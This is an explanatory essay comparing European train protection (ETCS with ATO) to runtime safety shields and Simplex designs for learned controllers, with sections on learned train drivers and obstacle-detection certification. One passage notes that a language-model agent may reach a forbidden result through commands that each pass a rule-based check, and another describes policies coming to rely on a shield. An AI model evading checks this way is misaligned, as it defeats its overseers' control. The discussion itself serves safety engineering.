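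Engineers can also check the sensors. Hobbs and colleagues recommend tests for missing signals and implausible values. In the F-16, for instance, a faulty navigation unit must not cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull towards the ground. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that systems with learned perception should never have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour, and proposes a Simplex switch to a verified controller. That works if the switch can rely on a simpler and more dependable measurement, because one mistake can make both the switch and the learned controller fail if they depend on the same camera and neural network.

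### Controllers that lean on the shield

A policy that always trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger. If the shield always stops a car before it hits a wall, a policy that keeps accelerating can earn as much reward as one that brakes by itself. If the shield later fails, that policy may be much more dangerous than one trained without a shield.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the training program can punish the proposal or credit it with the reward for the safe replacement, and this choice partly determines the outcome. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield has to stay on after training either way, because even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

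Adding the shield only after training can also cause chattering, because a policy that has never encountered the shield may keep proposing the same blocked action. Oh and colleagues therefore train and operate the policy with the same filter. They prove that this does not reduce performance in the long run if the filter blocks only actions that would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same principle to robots in a competitive game, where the policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. Oh and colleagues' proof assumes that the filter is switched on, so it does not apply to a policy whose filter has failed.

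The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training methods that penalise the policy when the filter has to correct it, so that it learns to propose safe actions itself. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method used during operation. When the neural network proposes an unsafe action, the trusted controller takes over while the network is retrained, and the network later regains control.

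Such penalties can make a policy too cautious. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot had to visit two areas while avoiding another robot. The policies trained with penalties took a longer route than necessary. The only policy that found the best route was trained without penalties and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions to choose from. Designers may therefore have to give up some performance to get a policy that is reasonably safe even without its shield.

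## How does ETCS supervision compare with those shields?

Together, ATO and ETCS have the structure of a Simplex system. ATO is the high-performance controller, the on-board ETCS computer is the decision module, and the emergency brake is the trusted fallback. The EBD bounds the states from which the emergency brake can still stop the train in time. The EBI, which lies further back, is the switching boundary.

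The two arrangements also have similar purposes. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation. European rail operators likewise wanted manufacturers to be able to change ATO without reopening the safety case for ETCS.

| Dimension | ETCS with ATO | Runtime shields |
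|---|---|---|
| State variables | Speed and position on one route | From two to more than forty |
| Safe stopped state | Usually | Often for cars, never for aircraft in flight |
| Source of the limits | Signalling and entered data | Written rules, models and often sensors |
| Sensors and hardware | ETCS has its own, and ATO uses its measurements | Often shared with the controller |
| Intervention | Mainly emergency braking, after which ATO stops driving | A corrected action or a change of controller |
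| Evidence of reliability | A tolerable failure rate per hour and SIL 4 development | Proofs about a model and simulated runs |
| Hazards outside the specification | Railway companies and suppliers divide them under EU law | Usually left to whoever builds or operates the system |

### Why a train is easier to protect

ETCS has to track only two changing quantities, the train's speed and its position along the route. The calculation also uses slopes and brake performance, but ETCS receives these as data. ETCS can therefore use one inequality to check whether the train still has room to stop.

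A simple description of a car needs five quantities: two coordinates, a direction, a speed and a steering angle. Every other vehicle adds at least four more, two for its position and two for its velocity. Describing a car among ten others therefore takes at least 45 quantities, far too many to check cell by cell on a grid.

The ETCS calculation is simple partly because interlockings and train detection, which lie outside ETCS, keep other trains off the route. Nobody reserves a stretch of road for a car, so a car's shield has to rely on assumptions about how other people will drive. If two cars approach each other, each travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 5 m/s², each needs 77 metres to stop. If only one brakes, it may stop in time and still be hit by the other.

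A stopped train is usually safe because the signalling does not let another train onto the track it occupies. A car that stops in a motorway lane has no such protection. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the F-16's fallback is a manoeuvre that Hobbs and colleagues describe as a predefined roll and pull, after which the aircraft is still flying. A walking robot that cuts its motors mid-step may fall over, so its fallback has to restore its balance before it stops.

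Stopping can be dangerous on the railway too. Passengers on a burning train in a tunnel may need it to keep moving, and an electric train that stops in a section without power cannot restart by itself. The trackside can send ETCS the locations where trains should not stop, but ERA's SUBSET-125 leaves acting on such track conditions to ETCS, other systems or the driver, not to ATO. None of this changes the EBI, because ETCS can only brake when a train is about to run out of room to stop.

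### Where the limits come from

The signalling sends ETCS its limits as data, whereas a shield on a robot often has to work them out from what its sensors detect. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of shield in a simulated shunting yard. A neural network looked for signals in images from videos of a real track, and a formally specified controller drove the train based on its detections. The shield kept the train from moving if the network found no signal where the shield's map showed one.

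With the shield, only 82.8 per cent of 500 runs ended without a dangerous situation. Without it, every run was safe, but only because the network kept detecting stop signals that were not there and the train hardly moved. A second program checked each detection with conventional image processing. It removed all the false detections but also rejected some correct ones, and with both safeguards only 63 per cent of runs were safe.

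The controller was meant to be safe if the network always recognised the signals correctly. ETCS also depends on correct inputs, as the missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines showed, but its inputs are wrong less often. Railways have spent decades making signalling data reliable, while the network in the shunting yard made mistakes in almost every run.

Shields can be better than ETCS at detecting a wrong model. Feng and colleagues tested their adaptive shield on a simulated train that started 1,000 metres from a station on a slope of unknown steepness. ETCS receives the slope from the trackside and does not correct it using the train's motion. It also keeps its assumed braking rate when a train slides, as at Talerddig, unless someone reports to it that the rails are slippery.

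ATO has part of such a feedback loop. Under SUBSET-125, ATO must report wheel slip to the trackside if another system on the train detects it. If the control centre can mark areas of poor grip, the trackside ATO must send this information to the trains concerned, which then adapt their driving. This may keep the next train from reaching the EBI, but it does not move the EBI.

In both arrangements, the guarantee covers only the written rules and depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. If the model of a water tank's inflow or a train's brakes is wrong, more reliable computers cannot make up for it.

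### Separate equipment

A shield cannot correct a controller if the same fault disables both. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The decision module and the fallback must run correctly, which a designer cannot assume if all three share a computer.

ETCS normally has its own computer. ATO relies on the speed and position that ETCS measures, so the two are not fully independent, but a fault in ATO cannot distort those measurements.

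This problem does not arise in many shield experiments, because the simulator gives the shield and the controller perfect information. An engineer who moves such a shield to a real vehicle has to provide the sensors, the computer and the connection to the brakes, and then show that they fail rarely enough. On a train, much of the cost of SIL 4 comes from this work.

### What happens when the protection intervenes

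ETCS measures how the train is moving and does not examine ATO's commands, whereas most of the shields described above check a proposed action before it takes effect. ETCS can therefore supervise a human driver and a computer in the same way, and it does not depend on ATO carrying out the commands it reports.

The price is some wasted distance. Take the passenger train that ATO brakes at 0.5 m/s², with a safe deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and a 4-second delay. ETCS calculates as if the train kept its speed during the delay, so ATO had to aim 14 metres short of the supervised location. Suppose instead that ETCS counted on the existing braking to continue for those 4 seconds. The train would lose 2 m/s in that time, and at any speed v above 2 m/s the EBI would lie

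4v − 4 + (v − 2)² / (2 × 0.7)

metres before the supervised location. The distance ATO needs to stop is v², which is greater by 0.286(v − 2)². This is never negative, so ATO could aim for the supervised location itself.

Marek's proposal to count measured deceleration would recover some of this distance. But ATO commands that braking, and ATO has no safety rating. If ATO released the brake just before ETCS intervened, the train could run too far. ETCS could safely count the braking only if the brake equipment were certain to hold its force until the emergency brake took over.

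Many shields replace one action and return control to the controller at the next step. In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback stays in control permanently after taking over. ETCS is closer to Simplex, because ATO stops driving as soon as the emergency brake comes on and only the driver can engage it again. A controller that needs a small correction every minute might therefore work well behind such a shield but would be useless under ETCS.

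### Evidence of reliability

Papers on shields rarely report a measure comparable to the hourly failure rate that ETCS must meet. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated robot crosses a slippery grid next to lava. The shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold of 1 or 0.1 per cent. With either threshold, it prevented most accidents, but a few still happened during training.

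These thresholds limit the risk of an action in a model, so they cannot be converted into equipment failures per hour, but they do give an idea of how far apart the two fields' risk limits are. If a threshold of 0.1 per cent applied to a whole one-hour journey, it would permit a million times as many dangerous events as the 10⁻⁹ per hour allowed for on-board ETCS equipment.

The same software can also calculate for the worst case. In a second task, the shield had a threshold of zero and allowed for any possible move by an adversary, and the robot learned to avoid capture. ETCS combines the two approaches by assuming the worst position error within a fixed bound but treating dry-rail braking probabilistically.

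### Who answers for everything else?

A shield's developers can prove that a robot will not hit a wall without considering whether it might drop something on a person. On the railway, the risk assessment required by EU law must also cover such hazards, and the exported constraints assign some of the resulting duties. This is an advantage over a robot whose shield covers only the hazards its designers thought of.

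The division of duties is still incomplete. After the ARCC freight trials, DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* concluded that the industry had yet to settle whether ATO, ETCS, the train or traffic management was responsible for which control tasks. At the time, train functions needed for automatic operation had no specifications compatible with ATO. Some of this work remains unfinished, including door opening on driverless trains.

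### Experiments with learned train drivers

Researchers have already tested shields on train drivers trained by machine learning, but only in simulation. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) describes neural networks trained to drive a 338-tonne metro train on a model of Line 17 in Chengdu, China. A journal article, *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025), later presented the method.

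At each step, the network received the train's position, speed and running time and chose how much traction or braking to apply. The reward fell if the train used more energy, deviated from its schedule or changed its acceleration abruptly. If the network proposed an action that broke the speed rules, a post-posed shield rejected it. A search program then simulated the safe alternatives a few steps ahead and picked the one with the highest expected reward.

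To keep the driver from relying on the shield, Zhao trained an additional network to imitate the best complete journeys, including the corrected actions. The table gives the results for two standard learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, over eight sections of line in both directions. The averages weight all 16 runs equally.

| Result | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Overspeeds | 0 | 0 |
| Average delay against the schedule | 14 s | 14 s |
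| Runs more than 30 s late on average | 2 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Corrections per run with a shield only | 41 | 61 |
| Corrections per run with the full method | 0.09 | 9.6 |

The additional network and the search greatly reduced the number of corrections, especially with SAC. Punctuality was poor, since Zhao allowed a margin of 30 seconds and several runs of about two minutes exceeded even that. The simulated train used less energy than the real operation in 31 of the 32 comparisons, but this is weak evidence of good driving, because only the simulated figures account for energy recovered during braking and a train that runs late can save energy by going more slowly.

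The absence of overspeeds is mainly evidence about the shield. To check whether the network was really driving, Zhao also replaced it with a constant command for full traction, which the shield corrected 102 times on one section. Networks sometimes drove safely but uselessly on sections they had not trained on. One took 1,147 seconds to complete a run scheduled for 276.

Zhao's worked example of a shield is also much simpler than ETCS. It keeps the train between 1 and 119 km/h on a line with a 120 km/h limit, and makes it coast between traction and braking. Taken literally, these rules would prevent the train from stopping and delay emergency braking. They include no end of authority, so they resemble ceiling speed monitoring and don't cover the harder problem of braking for a target.

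In another test, Zhao randomly altered up to half of the commands, and the train's speed followed nearly the same pattern as before. This shows some tolerance of imprecise control, but not what happens if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, which is the error that matters most for ETCS.

Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a safety filter closer to ETCS. Lyu and Miyatake's filter overrides commands that would break a speed limit or leave too little room to brake. They first trained their network on examples of expert driving, and it uses earlier states to help it allow for delays in traction and braking. On simulated sections of about 2 kilometres, with slopes and changing speed limits, the system outperformed four standard learning algorithms. Its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum under ideal conditions.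 The university's announcement gives no figures for violations, energy use, punctuality or how often the filter intervened.

### Could a learned driver run under ETCS?

At GoA2, a learned driver could probably run under ETCS without any change to the protection. SUBSET-125 leaves the speed algorithms to the supplier, and the bound on overspeed accidents holds however badly ATO drives. Computing time should not be an obstacle, since most of Zhao's calculations took less than 20 milliseconds and a typical control cycle lasts 200.

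Frequent interventions would be the main difficulty. Zhao's SAC driver needed about two corrections per hour of running time, and the DDPG driver needed more than 200. ETCS allows a train to exceed the speed limit slightly before it brakes, so many of the errors behind these corrections would not have triggered it. But if one in ten did, the SAC driver would trigger ETCS about once every five hours, whereas the earlier calculations for ATO assumed one error per 1,000 hours.

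A manufacturer could solve this by putting a second shield inside ATO. SUBSET-125 already separates the timetable speed from the maximum speed that avoids ETCS intervention. A neural network could plan the timetable speed while ordinary software kept the train away from the predicted EBI. This inner shield would need no safety rating for speed and distance, because ETCS would still supervise both if the shield failed.

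Testing would have to change more than the architecture would. A neural network's behaviour depends partly on its training data, and Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska warn in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* that safety then depends on whether those data are complete and unbiased. Tests of the finished automatic driver would therefore matter more.

Such tests are feasible because the unrated driver has to meet only a modest target. If it runs for 3,000 hours without triggering the emergency brake, we can be 95 per cent confident that it triggers the brake less than once per 1,000 hours. Twenty trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would complete this in 11 days. The trial would have to include slippery rails and other difficult conditions, and the manufacturer would have to repeat it after retraining the network. A network that kept learning in service would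 never have a fixed version to test. One weakness could also affect a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers differ in their habits.

Driverless operation would be harder to approve. Haxthausen and colleagues report that the railway standards in force in 2022 expressly excluded AI from functions above SIL 1. A new software standard has since replaced the one they examined, so a manufacturer would have to check whether the exclusion still applies. If it does, a network could plan a driverless train's speed, which requires SIL 1 according to the failure rates Foreste and colleagues calculated, but could not directly control its traction and brakes, which requires SIL 2. Zhao's networks control traction and brakes directly. This division fits Haxthausen and colleagues' recommendation to strictly separate AI from conventional control.

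Liability would probably change less. The railway companies would keep their duties for safe operation, and the ETCS supplier would still be responsible for the protection system. Disputes would more likely concern injuries that happen while the train is within the limits ETCS enforces, such as a passenger falling when the train brakes sharply. The manufacturer of a learned driver could not identify a line of code that caused the braking, so it would need to keep the exact version of the network, its training data and the train's recordings. The contract would also have to specify who is responsible if the railway retrains the network with its own data.

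### Language-model agents

The comparison weakens for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing messages and computer commands. A rule-based check can block some of these before they take effect, such as payments above a set amount or file deletions outside one folder. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a Simplex arrangement for physical systems that contain such models, but it relies on an explicit description of the system's state, verified safety constraints and a verified safe controller. An agent working with email and files often has none of these. No two numbers determine whether a message will cause harm, and an agent may reach a forbidden result through a series of commands that each pass the check. Halting the agent does not recall a message it has already sent. A limit on payments can work much like a speed limit if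 every payment must pass through the check. Engineers have no counterpart to the braking curve for harm that depends on what a message means or how someone will use it.

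## Does the arrangement still work when a machine must watch the track?

ETCS supervises the speed limits and the end of the movement authority, but it has no sensor for obstacles on the track, so it will let a train run at 160 km/h towards a fallen tree. Train detection is designed to detect trains and cannot be relied on to report a person, a car or a tree either. At GoA2 the driver watches for these obstacles. Collart-Dutilleul, Bon and colleagues (2023), in *Engineering for Critical Systems*, describe monitoring the surroundings as the driver's task, and expect ATO to leave the driver more attention for it.

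A railway that removes the driver can try to keep obstacles off the track with fences and platform doors, as metros do, or choose a line where obstacles are rare. Rio Tinto's unmanned ore trains have run since 2019 on a 1,500-kilometre network, but Haxthausen and colleagues point out that European lines are far busier and pass through towns and countryside where trains can meet almost any obstacle. On most main lines, a machine would therefore have to detect obstacles and react to them.

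A machine that watches the track can remain unrated, like ATO, if the safety case does not rely on it. Once the railway claims that the machine reduces the risk of collisions, the machine becomes part of the protection. ETCS brakes the train if ATO drives too fast, but no other system intervenes if a camera misses a person, so the railway has to show how often the machine fails.

### Perception, processing and driving

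The European design for driverless trains also includes a perception system, which gathers data about the surroundings so that the processing module can decide how to react.

Foreste and colleagues warn that perception and processing are hard to separate in a safety analysis, because a train that detects a person but does not react is as dangerous as one that detects nothing. Their strictest limit for the processing module is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If the cameras miss one person in a hundred, a module that meets this limit adds almost nothing to the risk, so the safety of the whole chain depends largely on the perception system.

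R2DATO assigned the hazards of perception to a separate analysis. The project's page on perception, *TE06 Enabler 6* from Europe's Rail, lists public safety analyses for automating functions, ATO and remote driving, but none for perception. The project has apparently published no limits for the perception system, although it has published limits for the modules that use the system's information.

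Other researchers' proposed targets differ widely. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for freight trains, which they equate with SIL 3. They consider this strict enough because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) cite a German analysis that arrived at levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, the latter only in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn (2025) set its limit as a proportion, allowing the system to miss 1 per cent of the obstacles it should detect.

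We can compare an hourly limit with a percentage only if we know how often obstacles appear. If a train meets one every 1,000 hours, a system that misses 1 per cent of them fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour, a hundred times the SIL 3 limit. The two targets would agree only if obstacles appeared once every 100,000 hours. A railway that accepted a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour might not need a safety integrity level for this function, because that rate falls into Basic Integrity. But the safety case would still depend on proof that the system misses only 1 per cent of obstacles.

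### Why learned detectors are hard to certify

Engineers cannot write down exactly what every person, animal or fallen branch looks like in a camera image, so they train neural networks on examples. Haxthausen and colleagues found in 2022 that the European railway standards gave no guidance on verifying such networks. Their source for the ban on AI above SIL 1 was a 2019 conference paper by Erskine and Milburn.

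The position has changed only slightly since then. Thomas and Conrad report that EN 50716, the current software standard, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when developers may use it, within what limits, or how to get it certified. This does not seem to be a clear ban above SIL 1, but it leaves manufacturers without a recognised way to obtain approval, which in practice may have much the same effect. EPSF (2024), the French rail safety authority, likewise writes that learned models raise new issues in demonstrating their level of safety.

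A learned detector is as hard to check against written requirements as a learned controller, so removing a ban would not solve the problem. Thomas and Conrad add that code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, is the usual measure of thorough testing but proves very little for a network, because a single random image can execute most of its code. Human reviewers also cannot judge by inspection whether a network is accurate and consistent, which leaves testing as the main source of evidence.

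Testing can provide much of the evidence that a system meets a target miss rate of 1 per cent. If the system detects 300 independent and representative obstacles in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. Showing with the same confidence that it stays below 10⁻⁷ misses per hour requires 30 million hours without a miss, or six years of service for a thousand trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

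Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the conditions in which a train operates into many small categories, such as a person on a curve in rain at dusk, each with its own requirements, training images and tests. They think these categories, together with careful control of the training data, could bring a single network to Basic Integrity, or perhaps to the first safety integrity level. Anything stricter would need additional safeguards around the network.

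### Independent channels and a voter

Haxthausen and colleagues propose limiting learned components to four functions: detecting obstacles, reading signals, refining the train's position and watching passengers as they board. A conventional central program, the kernel, decides when to brake, supervises the movement authority and controls the doors. Engineers can specify the kernel completely and certify it under the existing standards.

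Each of these functions has two channels with separate sensors. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a simpler sensor, such as a light curtain at the doors. A voter compares the results and chooses the safer one. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the voter. If the channels give different distances, the voter passes on the shorter one. If the channels contradict each other for long, the voter reports a fault and the train makes an emergency stop.

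For the learned channel, Haxthausen and colleagues use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The developers would have to show that the training images cover everything the train may encounter, and that the network bases its outputs on the right features of an image. For example, a network that recognises a child only by the doll the child is holding should fail the second requirement.

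The benefit of a second channel depends on whether the two channels miss different obstacles. If each misses one obstacle in a hundred and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only one time in 10,000. But suppose one obstacle in a thousand is nearly invisible to any camera, like a person in dark clothes in fog. The pair then misses about one in a thousand, and adding more cameras hardly helps.

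Haxthausen and colleagues thought the two channels could be treated as independent because they process images so differently. Gleirscher and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later called for a statistical test of this independence. They also concluded that a single learned channel cannot meet the SIL 3 limit. Their design uses three of the two-channel modules, and all three must agree before the train treats the track as clear. In their probabilistic model, this brings the rate of missed obstacles below 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. This calculation assumes that the modules are independent and that the surrounding software is developed to SIL 4, so real equipment may miss obstacles at a different rate.

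Part of their method deals with kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. They divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into groups. Two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's answer. Testers then draw random images of real obstacles until every group has come up at least once. If many images fit into no group, the developers have to retrain the network. With ℓ groups that occur with probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, the expected number of draws is

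E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓ x))] dx

For 100 equally common groups, this gives about 519 images. If one group accounts for one image in 10,000, the testers must draw at least 10,000 images on average to find it. Rare obstacles therefore determine the size of the test. Haxthausen and colleagues note that railways have far fewer suitable images than the car industry.

More channels also mean more false alarms. If each of six channels falsely reported an obstacle once in 100 hours, and the train braked every time, it would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours. Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals, so a designer cannot keep adding channels without limit.

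### How far ahead the sensors can see

A detector must recognise a person early enough for the train to respond. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes 49 GoA4 test runs in the Netherlands between June and September 2025, with a safety driver on board. The train slowed when someone entered a protection zone beside the track and stopped when someone was on or very near the track. If the perception system reported a fault, the train applied the full service brake and could not move again until the fault had cleared.

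In static daytime trials in a shunting yard, with good visibility, the system consistently detected people at 50 to 70 metres, and trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. The stereo camera's distance errors stayed below roughly 10 per cent up to 100 metres. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, was accurate to within 1 metre.

The example train from the earlier sections, with a safe deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and a 4-second delay, shows what these ranges mean.

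| Speed (km/h) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|
| 22 | 50 |
| 27 | 70 |
| 40 | 133 |
| 120 | 927 |
| 160 | 1,589 |

A train with these sensors could reliably stop for a person only at speeds up to 22 to 27 km/h. That is adequate for a shunting yard, where the team intended the system to be used. Haxthausen and colleagues set their limit at 120 km/h because they found no experimental evidence of reliable obstacle detection at higher speeds. But to stop from 120 km/h, a train needs more than thirteen times the longest distance at which the Dutch system consistently detected people, so approval for that speed would require sensors with a much longer range.

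The fault reaction is also limited, because it protects the train only when the system detects that it has lost its view of the track, for example after a camera failure. If a neural network classifies an image of a person as empty track, the system reports no fault and the train keeps going.

### Certified control

Certified control is a way to check a learned detector without building a second one. The network must output evidence for its answer, called a certificate. A small conventional program accepts or rejects the certificate, and only this program needs to be verified.

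Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, tried this on three German shunting signs. One means stop and the other two permit the train to pass. The checker looks for two similar shapes on each sign, and only their angle distinguishes the signs. The shapes are horizontal for stop and at 45 or 90 degrees for the others. The certificate contains the camera image, the sign type predicted by the network and the sign's location in the image. The checker finds the outlines in that part of the image and tests whether two of them are the right size, have similar areas and directions, and do not overlap. Their angle must also be within 18 degrees of the one expected for the predicted sign.

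For the test, the researchers pasted altered pictures of signs into images filmed from train cabs, producing 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. They ran three versions of one type of network.

| Network size (million parameters) | False detections, without and with checker | Correct detections, without and with checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 |
| 11.2 | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 |
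| 25.9 | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 |

The checker removed practically all false detections, which are dangerous because a train that wrongly detects a permission to pass may drive into danger. It took only 0.7 milliseconds per certificate. But even the best network found only 61 per cent of the signs, and 52 per cent with the checker. Certified control cannot recover a sign that the network has missed, since there is no certificate to check. In a later journal article, *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) still call for further research before anyone applies the method to other tasks.

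Gruteser and colleagues combined this checker with a safety shield in the simulated shunting yard described earlier. The combination was less safe than the shield alone. They wrote the controller and the shield in B, the language also used for checking track data. The shield stopped the train when the network missed a signal on the map, and it ignored detections where the map showed no signal.

This worked well against imaginary signals. Over 500 runs, the network produced 20,611 false detections and 9,155 correct ones, yet the train could still cover about 39 times the distance it managed without any safeguard. The dangerous runs arose when the network correctly recognised a permission to pass and the signal then changed back to stop. The shield no longer intervened, because the train had already found a signal at that place. Safety then depended on recognising the stop signal, and the checker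 sometimes rejected a correct detection of it. Exempting stop signals from the check raised the share of safe runs from 63.0 to 80.4 per cent.

Neither safeguard transfers easily to obstacles. A map of signal positions cannot show where a person will step onto the track. The checker removes false detections, but the dangerous mistake with an obstacle is to miss it. For certified control to help, the network would have to output evidence that the track is clear, such as two unbroken rails over the whole braking distance. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) takes a step in this direction. A network proposes where the track runs in the image, and a formally developed program tests whether this path is physically and geometrically possible. This helps the system search the right part of the image for obstacles, but it does not establish that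 the track is clear, and Lecomte leaves full certification to later work.

### The AutomatedTrain demonstration

Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners announced the results of their GoA4 research project, AutomatedTrain, in September 2026. According to Claij, an adapted Siemens Mireo received a start command, carried out its own checks, left the depot and ran to its departure station with nobody at the controls. The train used sensors, a digital map and precise positioning to recognise and react to obstacles.

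The engineers kept ATO and ETCS on the train and added a safety system called Advanced Vital Vehicle Operation. This system controls train preparation, direction of travel and braking functions. It also monitors the train's movement and brings it to a safe state after a fault. The engineers thus kept driving separate from protection and moved the driver's safety tasks into new protective equipment alongside ETCS.

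The conditions were much easier than those of an ordinary passenger service. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, specifies a train that carries no passengers and runs at no more than 40 km/h under ETCS Level 2 in Full Supervision mode. The scenario excludes level crossings and sections without power. Obstacle detection does not have to prevent collisions with other trains, because ETCS and the signalling keep trains apart.

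The demonstration therefore shows that the components can work together and that a train can prepare itself and reach its platform without a driver. The manufacturer CAF and the Dutch operator NS had already run a similar demonstration in 2023, in which an empty train ran by itself from a yard to Groningen station, a few kilometres away. Claij gives no detection ranges, missed obstacles or number of runs for AutomatedTrain, so we cannot tell from the announcement whether its perception would meet any of the proposed targets.

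### Are human drivers a low standard to match?

Train drivers often cannot stop in time either. Thomas and Conrad cite an estimate that drivers avoid only about 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. The argument is that a target such as SIL 3 is far too strict if the machine only has to do as well as the driver it replaces.

EU law permits a comparison with an existing system, which here would be the driver. Braband, in *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, saw no suitable reference system for many hazards and expected them to need an explicit risk estimate. Using the driver as the standard requires measuring what drivers actually do, which is difficult. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours, which would make the driver look much better than the collision estimate does. *Measuring Train Driver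 Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) provides better data, with 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle. The experiments varied the train's speed, the type of train protection, and the size and colour contrast of the obstacle.

Of 100 obstacles that a train would hit if nobody reacted, a driver avoids an estimated 30 in good visibility and hits the other 70. Without a driver or any replacement, the train hits all 100, an increase of 43 per cent. The driver's poor record lowers the standard for the machine, but the machine must still prevent a substantial number of collisions, and the railway has to show that it does.

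The estimate also does not separate failing to see an obstacle from seeing it too late to stop. Many drivers see the obstacle but don't have enough distance to stop. A machine that matches a driver's range and reaction time but misses 1 per cent of obstacles would avoid 29.7 of the 100 collisions, almost the same as a driver. On a fast line, a machine that detects every obstacle within 70 metres but none beyond that would avoid almost none of the collisions. A 1 per cent target therefore means little without a distance at which the machine must have detected the obstacle.

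A driver who cannot stop in time can still sound the horn to give people a chance to get off the track, and brake to make the impact less severe. The machine has to do both too. Foreste and colleagues assumed a daily test of the horn, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for the signal that indicates to the processing module whether the horn works. Drivers also notice things that no obstacle detector is designed to detect. Haxthausen and colleagues mention the sound of a breaking rail and the violent movement of a train that takes a set of points too fast.

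An average over all journeys is also too lenient at low speed, where drivers can usually stop. At 25 km/h the example train needs 62 metres, so a driver who sees a track worker 100 metres ahead can stop in time. Railways are trying out driverless trains first in depots, in yards and on short empty runs to the platform. A machine that matched only the 30 per cent average would be far worse there than the driver it replaced.
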